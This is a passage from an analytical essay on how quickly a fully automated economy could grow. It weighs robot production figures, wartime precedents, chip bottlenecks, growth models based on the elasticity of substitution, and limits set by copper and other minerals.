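| 50% | none | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | none | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because by then the limit is how fast machine makers and builders can expand. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most, because most of that capital still makes things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

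The planner's timetable could be too short because it assumes that full automation is available on the first day and that nobody hesitates. Actual investors might wait for proof that the robots work, and the first robot construction crews would probably be slow. The timetable could also be too long. Companies would have been buying robots and power equipment for years before AI could do every job, so the economy might start with a better mix of industries than it had in 2017.

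Binder expects that in the early years investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in them than before. For a year or two, people who looked at the prices of goods such as washing machines could conclude that the transition was making them poorer.

### How much AI-directed workers could add

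Until there are enough robots, people could do the manual work under AI direction. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the forum version of its note adds that this could happen within a few years. The estimate multiplies three factors, and the last column of the table gives more cautious values for each.

| Source of extra output | Forethought's factor | Cautious factor |
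|---|---|---|
| Workers perform more like the best ones | 2 | 1.5 |
| Firms run more like the best ones | 3 | 1.1 |
| More people do manual work | 2 | 1.4 |
| Combined | about 10 | about 2.3 |

For the first factor, Forethought cites studies in which the best workers at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. American labourers' wages also range from $13 to $26 an hour. An AI speaking through an earpiece could pass on knowledge and catch mistakes, but it couldn't supply strength, stamina or manual skill, and on an assembly line the machines set the pace. So the lower end of the 1.5 to 2 range seems safer. Forethought rounds up partly because AI might find methods that no present worker uses.

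The second factor looks much too high. Forethought puts the top firms' output at about three times the average, but Binder calculates that the best plants produce only about 50% more. Binder assumes AI could close a third of that gap, which would raise output by around 12%. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* attributes the rest of the gap to location, pricing and measurement errors. Forethought and Binder may be measuring different things, because a firm can produce three times as much per worker by owning more machines, which better management wouldn't supply.

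There is also some double counting, since part of what makes a good firm productive is that it has good workers.

The third factor comes from office workers whose jobs AI has taken. If they doubled the manual workforce, many would have to share existing equipment or work at night. Binder's free-labour growth rate is about 40% higher at emergency running than at present, which roughly indicates how much more the same equipment could produce. Extra workers would add more output in jobs that need few machines, such as fitting pipes or laying bricks.

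A tenfold increase would also need roughly ten times as much steel and power. In Binder's model, electricity output grows only about fourfold in six years, even with robots doing all the work. Tenfold growth within a few years is therefore hard to believe unless each unit of energy produces much more. A doubling is more plausible, and it would be valuable because the extra output would come when robots are scarcest.

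### How many robots there are now

Epoch AI estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arm | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

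Among robots, arms already do most of the industrial work, and their production is growing slowly. Humanoid production is growing fast, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Epoch AI therefore considers the six-month doubling time an unreliable guide to what would happen if humanoids became useful.

Epoch AI estimates how fast production could grow if demand for capable robots jumped at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

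The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the world's whole supply, they could build about 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times as many as in 2025. If production doubled every six months, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

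Neither space nor labour looks like a serious limit on producing humanoid robots. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

These figures are for an expansion run by ordinary people, without robots that help to build robots, so they are closer to a minimum for a superintelligence than to a forecast, provided there is enough demand. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which is above Epoch's plausible range for two years later. Binder's less demanding model has about 20 million robots in total after four years, which manufacturers could roughly match if they were making 10 million a year by the end of the third year.

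### Wartime production and the Shanghai factory

Past emergencies give some idea of how much faster people can build when they badly want to. Epoch AI compares how production of several goods grew before and after demand suddenly rose. The last column of the table shows the later growth as doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
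| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

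Wartime planners could take steel, workers and whole car factories from the rest of the economy, so output of a single product could double every six months while total output grew far more slowly. Early robot production could also draw on the rest of the economy, but this would stop being possible once robots and their factories made up most of it. These records therefore support the idea that robot production could grow quickly at first, but they are weak evidence about whether the whole economy could double in a year.

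The wartime conversion times also reflect human planning under pressure. A superintelligence could presumably do better, but some of the time went into physical work. Ford recently took 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. In *AI 2027*, superintelligences convert factories about five times as fast as people did during the war. If Louisville is a fair guide, at that speed a very large plant would be stripped and refitted in about two months, including the time to make and test the new equipment.

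The usual example of fast construction is Tesla's Shanghai factory, famously built in 168 days. Published times range up to ten months, depending on which events mark the start and finish. Epoch AI counts eight months from breaking ground to the first trial cars. The 168 days are probably working days, which would come to a little under eight months. If so, Binder's six-month figure for current best practice is slightly optimistic. This hardly affects his growth rates, because the average lag is only half the construction time.

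Most large factories in China take 10 to 12 months to build, while equivalent projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. The physical work is much the same, which suggests that faster building doesn't always need better technology. But the Shanghai factory was one project with a strong local supply industry behind it. If a thousand such factories were started in the same month, their builders would all be waiting for the same cranes and presses.

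### Chips

Chip production is harder to speed up than any of this. ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that this will not fully meet demand and that the company is looking for ways to expand further.

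In an online exchange with Binder, one reader argued that chips might hold back an automated economy after its fourth doubling, even if they didn't hold back the first. If the economy doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large after four years. Lithography capacity growing at 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, so it would be only 2.9 times as large. That would leave about 80% less lithography capacity for each unit of output than at the start.

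Binder answered that the industry could make up for long waits by expanding more. The reader objected that this depends on whether extra money can speed up a very complex industry. ASML's position in 2026 is some evidence that extra money can't do so quickly. The company made a profit of €5 billion in one quarter, and Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, describes customers eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030. Yet ASML planned to grow by only 30% a year.

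The evidence isn't conclusive, because ASML is allowing for another fall in demand. A company that expected the whole economy to double every year would take larger risks, and so would its suppliers. But they would still need time to build the workshops that make the optics.

Lead times can also be misleading. A power transformer takes about three months to make, although customers wait years for one. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* therefore counts only manufacturing time. It puts the time to make an advanced chip at 90 days, which AI might cut to a third. Leaving out the queue is right for calculating long-run growth, when there are already enough factories for every product. During the transition, though, the queue is a large part of the problem, and it gets shorter only if suppliers' output grows faster than their customers' orders.

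A shortage of chips would matter more if each robot needed more computing. On Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips could control about 30 robots working around the clock. Twenty million robots would need some 670,000 servers, costing about $280 billion, less than half the price of the robots. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the servers would cost $28 trillion and chips would clearly be the bottleneck.

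Better software and older chip designs could both ease the shortage. Forethought puts the doubling time for the efficiency of AI algorithms at a year or less, so the same chips could run about 16 times as many robots after four years, more than enough to close the gap in the reader's example. Another participant in the exchange thought manufacturers could scale up older chip designs more easily. These chips would take more space and power for the same work, but making them doesn't require ASML's most advanced machines. The shortage could therefore delay the transition by some years without permanently holding growth to 30%.

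### The case for a delay of decades

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every person died. That would require automated mines, power plants and chip factories, and robots to repair them all. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee expects a much longer wait, with a median of 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

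Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University, where wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repair costs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profits.

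Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, suggested that the incentives differ. Delivering lunch more cheaply was never worth much, whereas automating chip factories could be worth an enormous amount if it let companies build more of them. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable but doubted that a lack of workers was what limited them. Collier's point is a good reason not to treat delivery robots as typical, but it is weakened because ASML's customers are waiting in line for machines despite having every incentive to hurry.

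Cotra also thinks that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If that is right, a better AI could make existing machines useful almost immediately. Lee doubts this. Human hands have a dense sense of touch that no robot matches, and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, even if its software were excellent.

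At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock earns about $5,000 a week. If its elbow breaks every week, that is a nuisance when the repair costs $500 and takes an afternoon, but the robot loses money if it has to go back to the factory each time for a $10,000 repair. As robots become common, the value of their work would fall, so they would have to become more reliable or cheaper to repair. Robots could do the repairs themselves, as long as enough of them were working at any one time.

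Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra answers that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The first answer is convincing if companies automate while the experts are still at work. The second depends on how many trials the AI needs, because each trial batch of advanced chips takes about three months.

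Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. His median of 50 years therefore leaves about 30 years or more for developing the prototype. That seems long if AI soon surpasses the best human engineers. Lee's experience is with human engineers at companies with limited budgets, so it is weaker evidence about what millions of faster AI engineers could do. He agrees that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", but thinks it might need an entirely different technology that takes decades to develop.

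The self-sufficiency that Lee forecasts is also a stricter condition than rapid growth. He thinks that AI could in principle run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. An economy that still needed tens of millions of people could grow quickly for a time, so even if Lee's forecast is right, unusually fast growth could begin much earlier.

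Binder considers slow adoption a minor issue because nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years' delay is small by comparison. This addresses the concern that companies will be slow to buy robots that already work, but not Lee's expectation that good robots will arrive decades late.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots manufacturers make and how good the robots' hands are, and Lee would pay particular attention to repair costs. A rapid rise in production would make Lee think he was wrong. Production has risen rapidly, but this is weak evidence against him as long as most buyers want the robots for research and publicity. A large order from a warehouse company that had already used the robots for a year would be much stronger evidence.

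### Regulation and restraint

Governments could also slow the transition, intentionally or not. If rules kept the average construction time at two years instead of one, the average lag would rise from six months to a year. With half of output invested, the first doubling of electricity would then take 5.8 years instead of 4.3. Ordinary building regulations would therefore delay the transition by a year or two. Only rules that banned robots or capped their numbers could hold growth near its present rate.

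Binder argues that such rules would be unstable. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring robots and AI, and the temptation to build them would last indefinitely. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including of weapons.

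The argument is strong for an economy already growing at full speed, but weaker for the first few years. As long as electricity supply takes four years to double, a country with a two-year lead would have less than twice the power supply of a similar rival, although it might have many more machine tools and robots. Other governments would have some time to notice and respond. They might negotiate, but they might also build robots of their own.

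Binder also assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere. That may be true of robot factories, but the most advanced AI chips depend on ASML's lithography machines. A few governments acting together could ration those machines and so limit the computing power for new robots. Their control would weaken as AI became able to run on older chips, or once an automated industry somewhere could make its own lithography machines.

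## The economists' argument from tasks that stay slow

Regulation and slow construction could delay an automated economy by a few years. Some growth economists expect a much longer delay, for a reason that would still apply if robots were cheap and nobody restricted them. Their argument goes like this:

1. Almost everything an economy makes requires many different tasks.
2. Doing more of one task makes up for very little of another.
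3. Machines will take over some tasks much later than others, and people improve only slowly at the tasks they keep.
4. So total output will grow at roughly the pace of the slow tasks, however fast the others improve.

Suppose robots could put up the walls and roof of a house in an hour, but an electrician still needed two weeks to wire it. A builder who couldn't hire more electricians would finish hardly any more houses than before.

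The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that one can't replace the other at all. At one, people spend the same share of their money on an input however cheap it becomes. The argument holds only if the elasticity is below one, so that people spend a smaller share on whatever machines make cheap.

### From cost disease to weak links

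The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that are hard to improve take up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in their 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggesting that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve" more than on what we do well.

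They call this a "weak link" economy, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer, who was thinking partly of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The whole shuttle exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold.

Aghion and his co-authors also showed that growth can stay steady even while a lot of work is being automated. Suppose that every year machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks people still do. Eventually machines do nearly everything, but growth stays constant and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes to the few things that still need people.

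Computers are the best evidence for a low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of American business income that pays for information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, companies would have kept spending a growing share of their money on it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites a study of American history by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries slowed overall productivity growth.

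### When machines do 95% of the tasks

Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks and the same number of workers on each. If *X*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, output is

*Y* = [(1/100) Σ *X*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Every *X*ᵢ starts at 1, so output is also 1. Now let machines do 95 of the tasks in unlimited amounts. When *σ* is below one, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so those 95 terms fall to zero. Only the five human tasks remain in the sum, and output becomes

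*Y* = 0.05^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)) = 20^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

This assumes that the displaced workers do no other work. If they all move to the remaining five tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers, and output rises another 20-fold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if displaced workers do nothing | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
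| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

With no substitution between tasks, automating 95% of the economy doesn't raise output until the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and then output rises twentyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises twentyfold if the workers stay put and 400-fold if they move. The immediate effect is probably closer to the middle column, which assumes they haven't moved, since a lawyer can't become an electrician in a month. Over a couple of decades, the right-hand column, which assumes they have, is a better guide.

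The most strikingly small estimates in this literature come from assuming that no workers move to other tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2%. Cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labour, accounts for about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited automation of all of it would raise GDP by about 19%.

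That second figure is a poor guide to the long run. If the displaced office workers doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. If the amount of machinery and buildings also doubled, the gain would be about 140%.

Nobody knows the right elasticity for changes this large. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti think the figure for individual tasks should be no higher, because the usual estimates include the gain from handing whole tasks to machines. They used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. In the example, this revision cuts the eventual gain from 400-fold to 72-fold. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, which are weak evidence about a world where most tasks cost almost nothing.

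### Jones and Tonetti's projections

To turn the argument into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast tasks had been automated in the past. They had ChatGPT list the tasks that an industry has always needed and estimate how automated each one was, year by year. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. About 1.7% of the tasks that people still did were automated each year.

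From this, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. They call the measurement "heroic", which is fair, because the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1 if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate were twice the true rate.

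They then simulate the economy with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one version, where machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. The often-quoted gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 come from the January draft.

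In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is almost 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a later run, in Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13%. The fast version begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate. If the break with the past hasn't started yet, the dates in this version should be later.

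Even in the slow version, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. But this takes so long that the acceleration is hard to see this century.

Jones and Tonetti also test what happens if people always have to do 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. The 3% limit makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slow version, but determines whether growth explodes by 2060 in the fast one. Permanently human tasks therefore matter much more for where growth ends up than for the next decade or two.

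### How quickly the remaining tasks would have to go

The model has a simple rule for the effect of automation on growth. Let *x* be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the stock of machines keeps pace, automation adds

*x*/(1 − *σ*)

to the yearly growth of output per person. With an elasticity of 0.3 and the historical *x* of 1.7%, automation adds about 2.4 percentage points. To add 10 points, *x* would have to be about 7%, which means halving the number of human tasks every ten years. That is four times the historical pace in private business and less than twice the 4% that Jones and Tonetti use for the computer industry.

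Double-digit growth is therefore possible even when weak links strongly limit output. Whether it happens depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do, and there are good reasons to doubt that the historical pace will continue. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because that would be most profitable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that companies can build in large numbers. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a model.

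The point about directing research at bottlenecks seems the strongest of these, although money doesn't always remove bottlenecks quickly, as the wait for ASML's lithography machines shows. Digital workers would help most with tasks done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades include comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of these aren't done on a computer.

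Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is mostly right, because an economy can build more robots much faster than it can raise more electricians. But a machine that is slow to make and has no substitute could then become the weak link.

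The list of slow tasks also includes very few that a robot factory needs. For example, an industrial explosion would need wiring but could continue without kindergarten teachers.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an economy that doubles every year. Their objection is that such a model relies on several assumptions that would all have to be true at once:

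1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things machines make. Messy jobs, services in which customers want a human being, and scarce physical inputs would otherwise absorb the money.
3. Somebody buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

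They think at least some of these will fail, which is why they prefer a baseline of 4–5% and consider growth above 10% so unlikely, though they describe the uncertainty as enormous. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, a safer position than the claim about 10%.

The economists argue partly from arithmetic. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be a big change for a rich country. At 16.6% a year, it would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. These figures are a useful check on casual claims about growth rates. But they don't show that high rates are impossible, since China's economy quadrupled about every 15 years while catching up with richer countries.

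The five conditions aren't independent, since an AI that could run the whole economy could presumably do research too. Treating them as independent can make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 60% chance, for example, the chance of all five would come out at about 8%. Explosive technology growth also isn't strictly necessary, because Binder's yearly doubling uses 2017 methods.

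Fast, economy-wide automation is the condition that matters most. If the whole economy grew as fast as electricity does in Binder's model of the transition, it would grow nearly 20% a year from the day full automation became available. Moll and Imas would therefore probably be wrong if machines could do nearly every job by the early 2030s, but they could easily be right if this took until the late 2030s.

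In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) similarly separates technology from economics. He thinks even readers who accept the technological argument of *AI 2040* should find its economic argument weak.

### Models in which machines replace workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, start from the opposite assumption. In their models, AI makes capital such a good substitute for labour that the elasticity between the two rises above one. The extreme case is

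*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *B* is how much each worker produces. *A* is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* stays the same, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If research raises *A*, growth keeps accelerating.

Their conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and they don't estimate how likely the assumption is to come true. They do argue that it eventually will. Suppose we could build a machine that can do any job, but only at an absurd price. As the economy grows and wages rise, the machine will at some point be cheaper than a worker. People would then keep doing a task forever only if no machine could do it at any price, or if customers insisted on a person. But wages might take a very long time to rise that far, so the argument is a better answer to claims about the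 distant future than to Moll and Imas.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023, when AI could do far less. They found that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified. Their main doubts included regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation, and people are still arguing about all of these three years later.

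*GATE* (2025), a model that Epoch AI hosts online, links AI development to the rest of the economy. Its key assumption is that computing power and better algorithms determine how much work AI can automate. Investors pay for more computing power, which automates more tasks and produces more money to invest. That assumption seems reasonable for office work. For plumbing and repairs, it holds only if robots are limited by their intelligence rather than their hands, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether they are.

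### Why robots could multiply while GDP grows slowly

Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without any help, but consumer goods and services still need people. If the stock of machines is *K*, a fraction *s* of it makes new machines, and the rest works alongside *L* people, consumption might be

*C* = [(1 − *s*)*K*]^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

If *α* is one third and the stock of machines doubles every year, consumption doubles every three years. This formula assumes an elasticity of exactly one. With a lower elasticity, consumption would grow only about as fast as people became more productive, even if the number of machines still doubled every year.

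GDP growth weights each product's growth roughly by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods double every year while everything else grows by 2%. GDP grows by about 5% if those goods account for 3% of spending, and by about 31% if they account for 30%. So Moll and Imas's baseline could describe an economy in which the number of robot factories doubles every year, as long as people spend little on what the factories make.

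That share might fall for the same reason that farming's did. If robots made cars and furniture almost free, people might spend most of their money on things that robots couldn't provide. Korinek suggests childcare, live sport, the arts and religious services, where customers may value having a human provide the service. Spending on a product can last long after something better replaces it. People still spend a lot on horses and sailboats, though hardly anybody needs them for transport.

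But the share could also rise. If owners reinvested as much as Binder expects, spending on machines would be a large part of GDP, and GDP would grow quickly too. The difference between robot growth and GDP growth should be largest when the automated sector is small, or when its owners mostly want to consume human services.

Measurement errors could widen or narrow the gap. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution because they include huge spending on equipment, and that they can understate its later effect on other industries. Companies also record much of the cost of training models as an ordinary expense instead of an investment.

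GDP is useful for estimating tax revenue or wages, but the production of energy, steel and machine tools is a better guide to whether a superintelligence could quickly build an enormous industry or army. As Coey (2025) argues, slow overall growth is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and with big improvements in living standards.

### Who would buy the output

If machines took most people's jobs, those people might be unable to afford what the machines made. It seems the factories would then run out of customers and stop growing.

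But if the money from a factory's sales no longer goes to workers, it goes to the owners of factories, land and AI, who can spend it on themselves or on more machines. During an industrial explosion, most of the output is machines, power stations and buildings, which other factories buy. For the fastest growth rates, Binder assumes that households buy nothing.

The owners would still need a reason to keep investing. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep getting more productive, the return on investment becomes so high that saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. This doesn't hold if extra consumption loses its value faster and faster as people get richer.

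The Ramsey formula implies that this effect would have to be very strong to prevent fast growth. Suppose the economy could grow by 60% a year if it reinvested everything, and people discount the future by 10% a year. Even if *η*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value, were 5 instead of the usual 1 to 2, the economy would grow by about 10% a year.

Investment also depends on who owns the capital. Today, people who live off capital save more than people who live off wages, so moving income from workers to owners should increase investment. But if most of the capital belonged to retirees who wanted to spend it soon, investment might fall.

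The objection is stronger for the first few years. Workers who lose their jobs would cut their spending immediately, while new factories take time to plan. A company whose sales fall might cancel a factory that would have been profitable if everyone else had kept building. That could cause a serious recession and delay the transition, but governments could respond by giving people money or ordering factories themselves. A country in an arms race, or an AI that controlled its own factories, wouldn't need consumers.

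### Horizon, measure and premise

Much of the apparent conflict between Binder and the economists comes from their different time horizons. Moll and Imas stop at about 2041, while Binder's calculation gives no date for full automation. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Differences in measurement explain less. They could reconcile 5% GDP growth with a small robot sector that doubles every year, but not with an economy that puts half its output into new factories.

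The most important disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, especially the manual ones needed to build more machines. Changing only how fast machines improve moves Jones and Tonetti's projected growth rate for 2040 from below 2.5% to almost 10%. This disagreement is also why Bayesian Investor expects 30% growth in the same year that Moll and Imas would be surprised to see 10%.

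Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI, since they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree. An economist who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs a lot of evidence to expect something else. Better chatbots won't provide much, because the weak-link argument already allows for unlimited progress in cognitive work. A robot that could rewire an old building for less than an electrician charges would be much better evidence, because Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep that job for decades.

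## Limits set by minerals, energy and heat

Robots that could do every job would still need metal to build with and energy to run on. Minerals and energy can limit how fast an economy grows, how large it gets, or both. A solar panel must run for some time before it produces as much energy as it took to make, which limits how fast panels can power the production of more panels. The sunlight that reaches the Earth limits the economy's size, but has little effect on growth until the economy uses much of it.

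If the limit on size is *R* times the economy's present size, an economy growing at a continuous rate *g* reaches it after

*t* = ln(*R*)/*g*

If the limit is an economy a thousand times today's size, we would take more than 230 years to reach it at 3% annual growth, but only ten years if the economy doubled every year. Nothing can grow forever on a finite planet, but we can't infer from this whether the first few doublings would be slow.

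### Poorer ores

Miners generally use the best deposits first, so metals can become expensive long before they run out. The grade of an ore is the metal's share of its weight. At the present average grade for copper, about 0.5%, a mine has to process 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and at half that grade, 400 tonnes. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills first turn any copper ore into a concentrate that is about 30% copper.

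*The AI industrial explosion* therefore assumes that the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal doubles when the ore grade halves. This is a reasonable middle estimate. A study of 34 metals found that the energy needed per tonne rises more slowly than this, partly because the study included smelting. Another study, which covered only mining and milling, found that it rises faster, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely.

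The rule stops working for copper at a grade of about 0.1%. In 1976 the geologist Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms, with little in between. Some of the metal is in separate mineral grains, which a mill can sort from the waste rock. Most of the rest is single atoms inside ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting them means chemically destroying the rock. That takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne, a jump known as Skinner's mineralogical barrier. Iron and aluminium are too common to have this barrier.

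Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy that doubled its buildings and machines without changing their design would therefore need about as much again.

| Size of the economy | Copper mined since mining began (million tonnes) | Grade of the ore then in use | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
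| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because it requires 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, while workable deposits, including undiscovered ones, are estimated to hold 5 to 6 billion tonnes in total. Binder also expects the smooth trend to break down at about this point. An economy ten times as large would have to use less copper in each machine or start extracting copper from ordinary rock.

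Using less copper is much easier, because aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section and has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs only about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which would be awkward in a robot's joints but acceptable in most factories. Switching would avoid a shortage of ore, since aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, but it would require more power, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity.

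Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Powerful magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, a rare-earth element. Deposits contain the rare earths in fixed proportions, so getting enough dysprosium means mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other material. Ferrite magnets, the alternative, store about a tenth as much energy. That difference matters for compact motors, but producers who needed dysprosium quickly could mine the extra rare earths and discard most of them.

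### Why oil runs short first

To test how much depletion would slow an automated economy, Binder raises the amount of equipment that mines and wells need. The economy starts with a growth rate of 0.79 a year, with plants running at emergency levels and no construction lags.

| Deposits that become harder to exploit | Growth with 2 times the equipment | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
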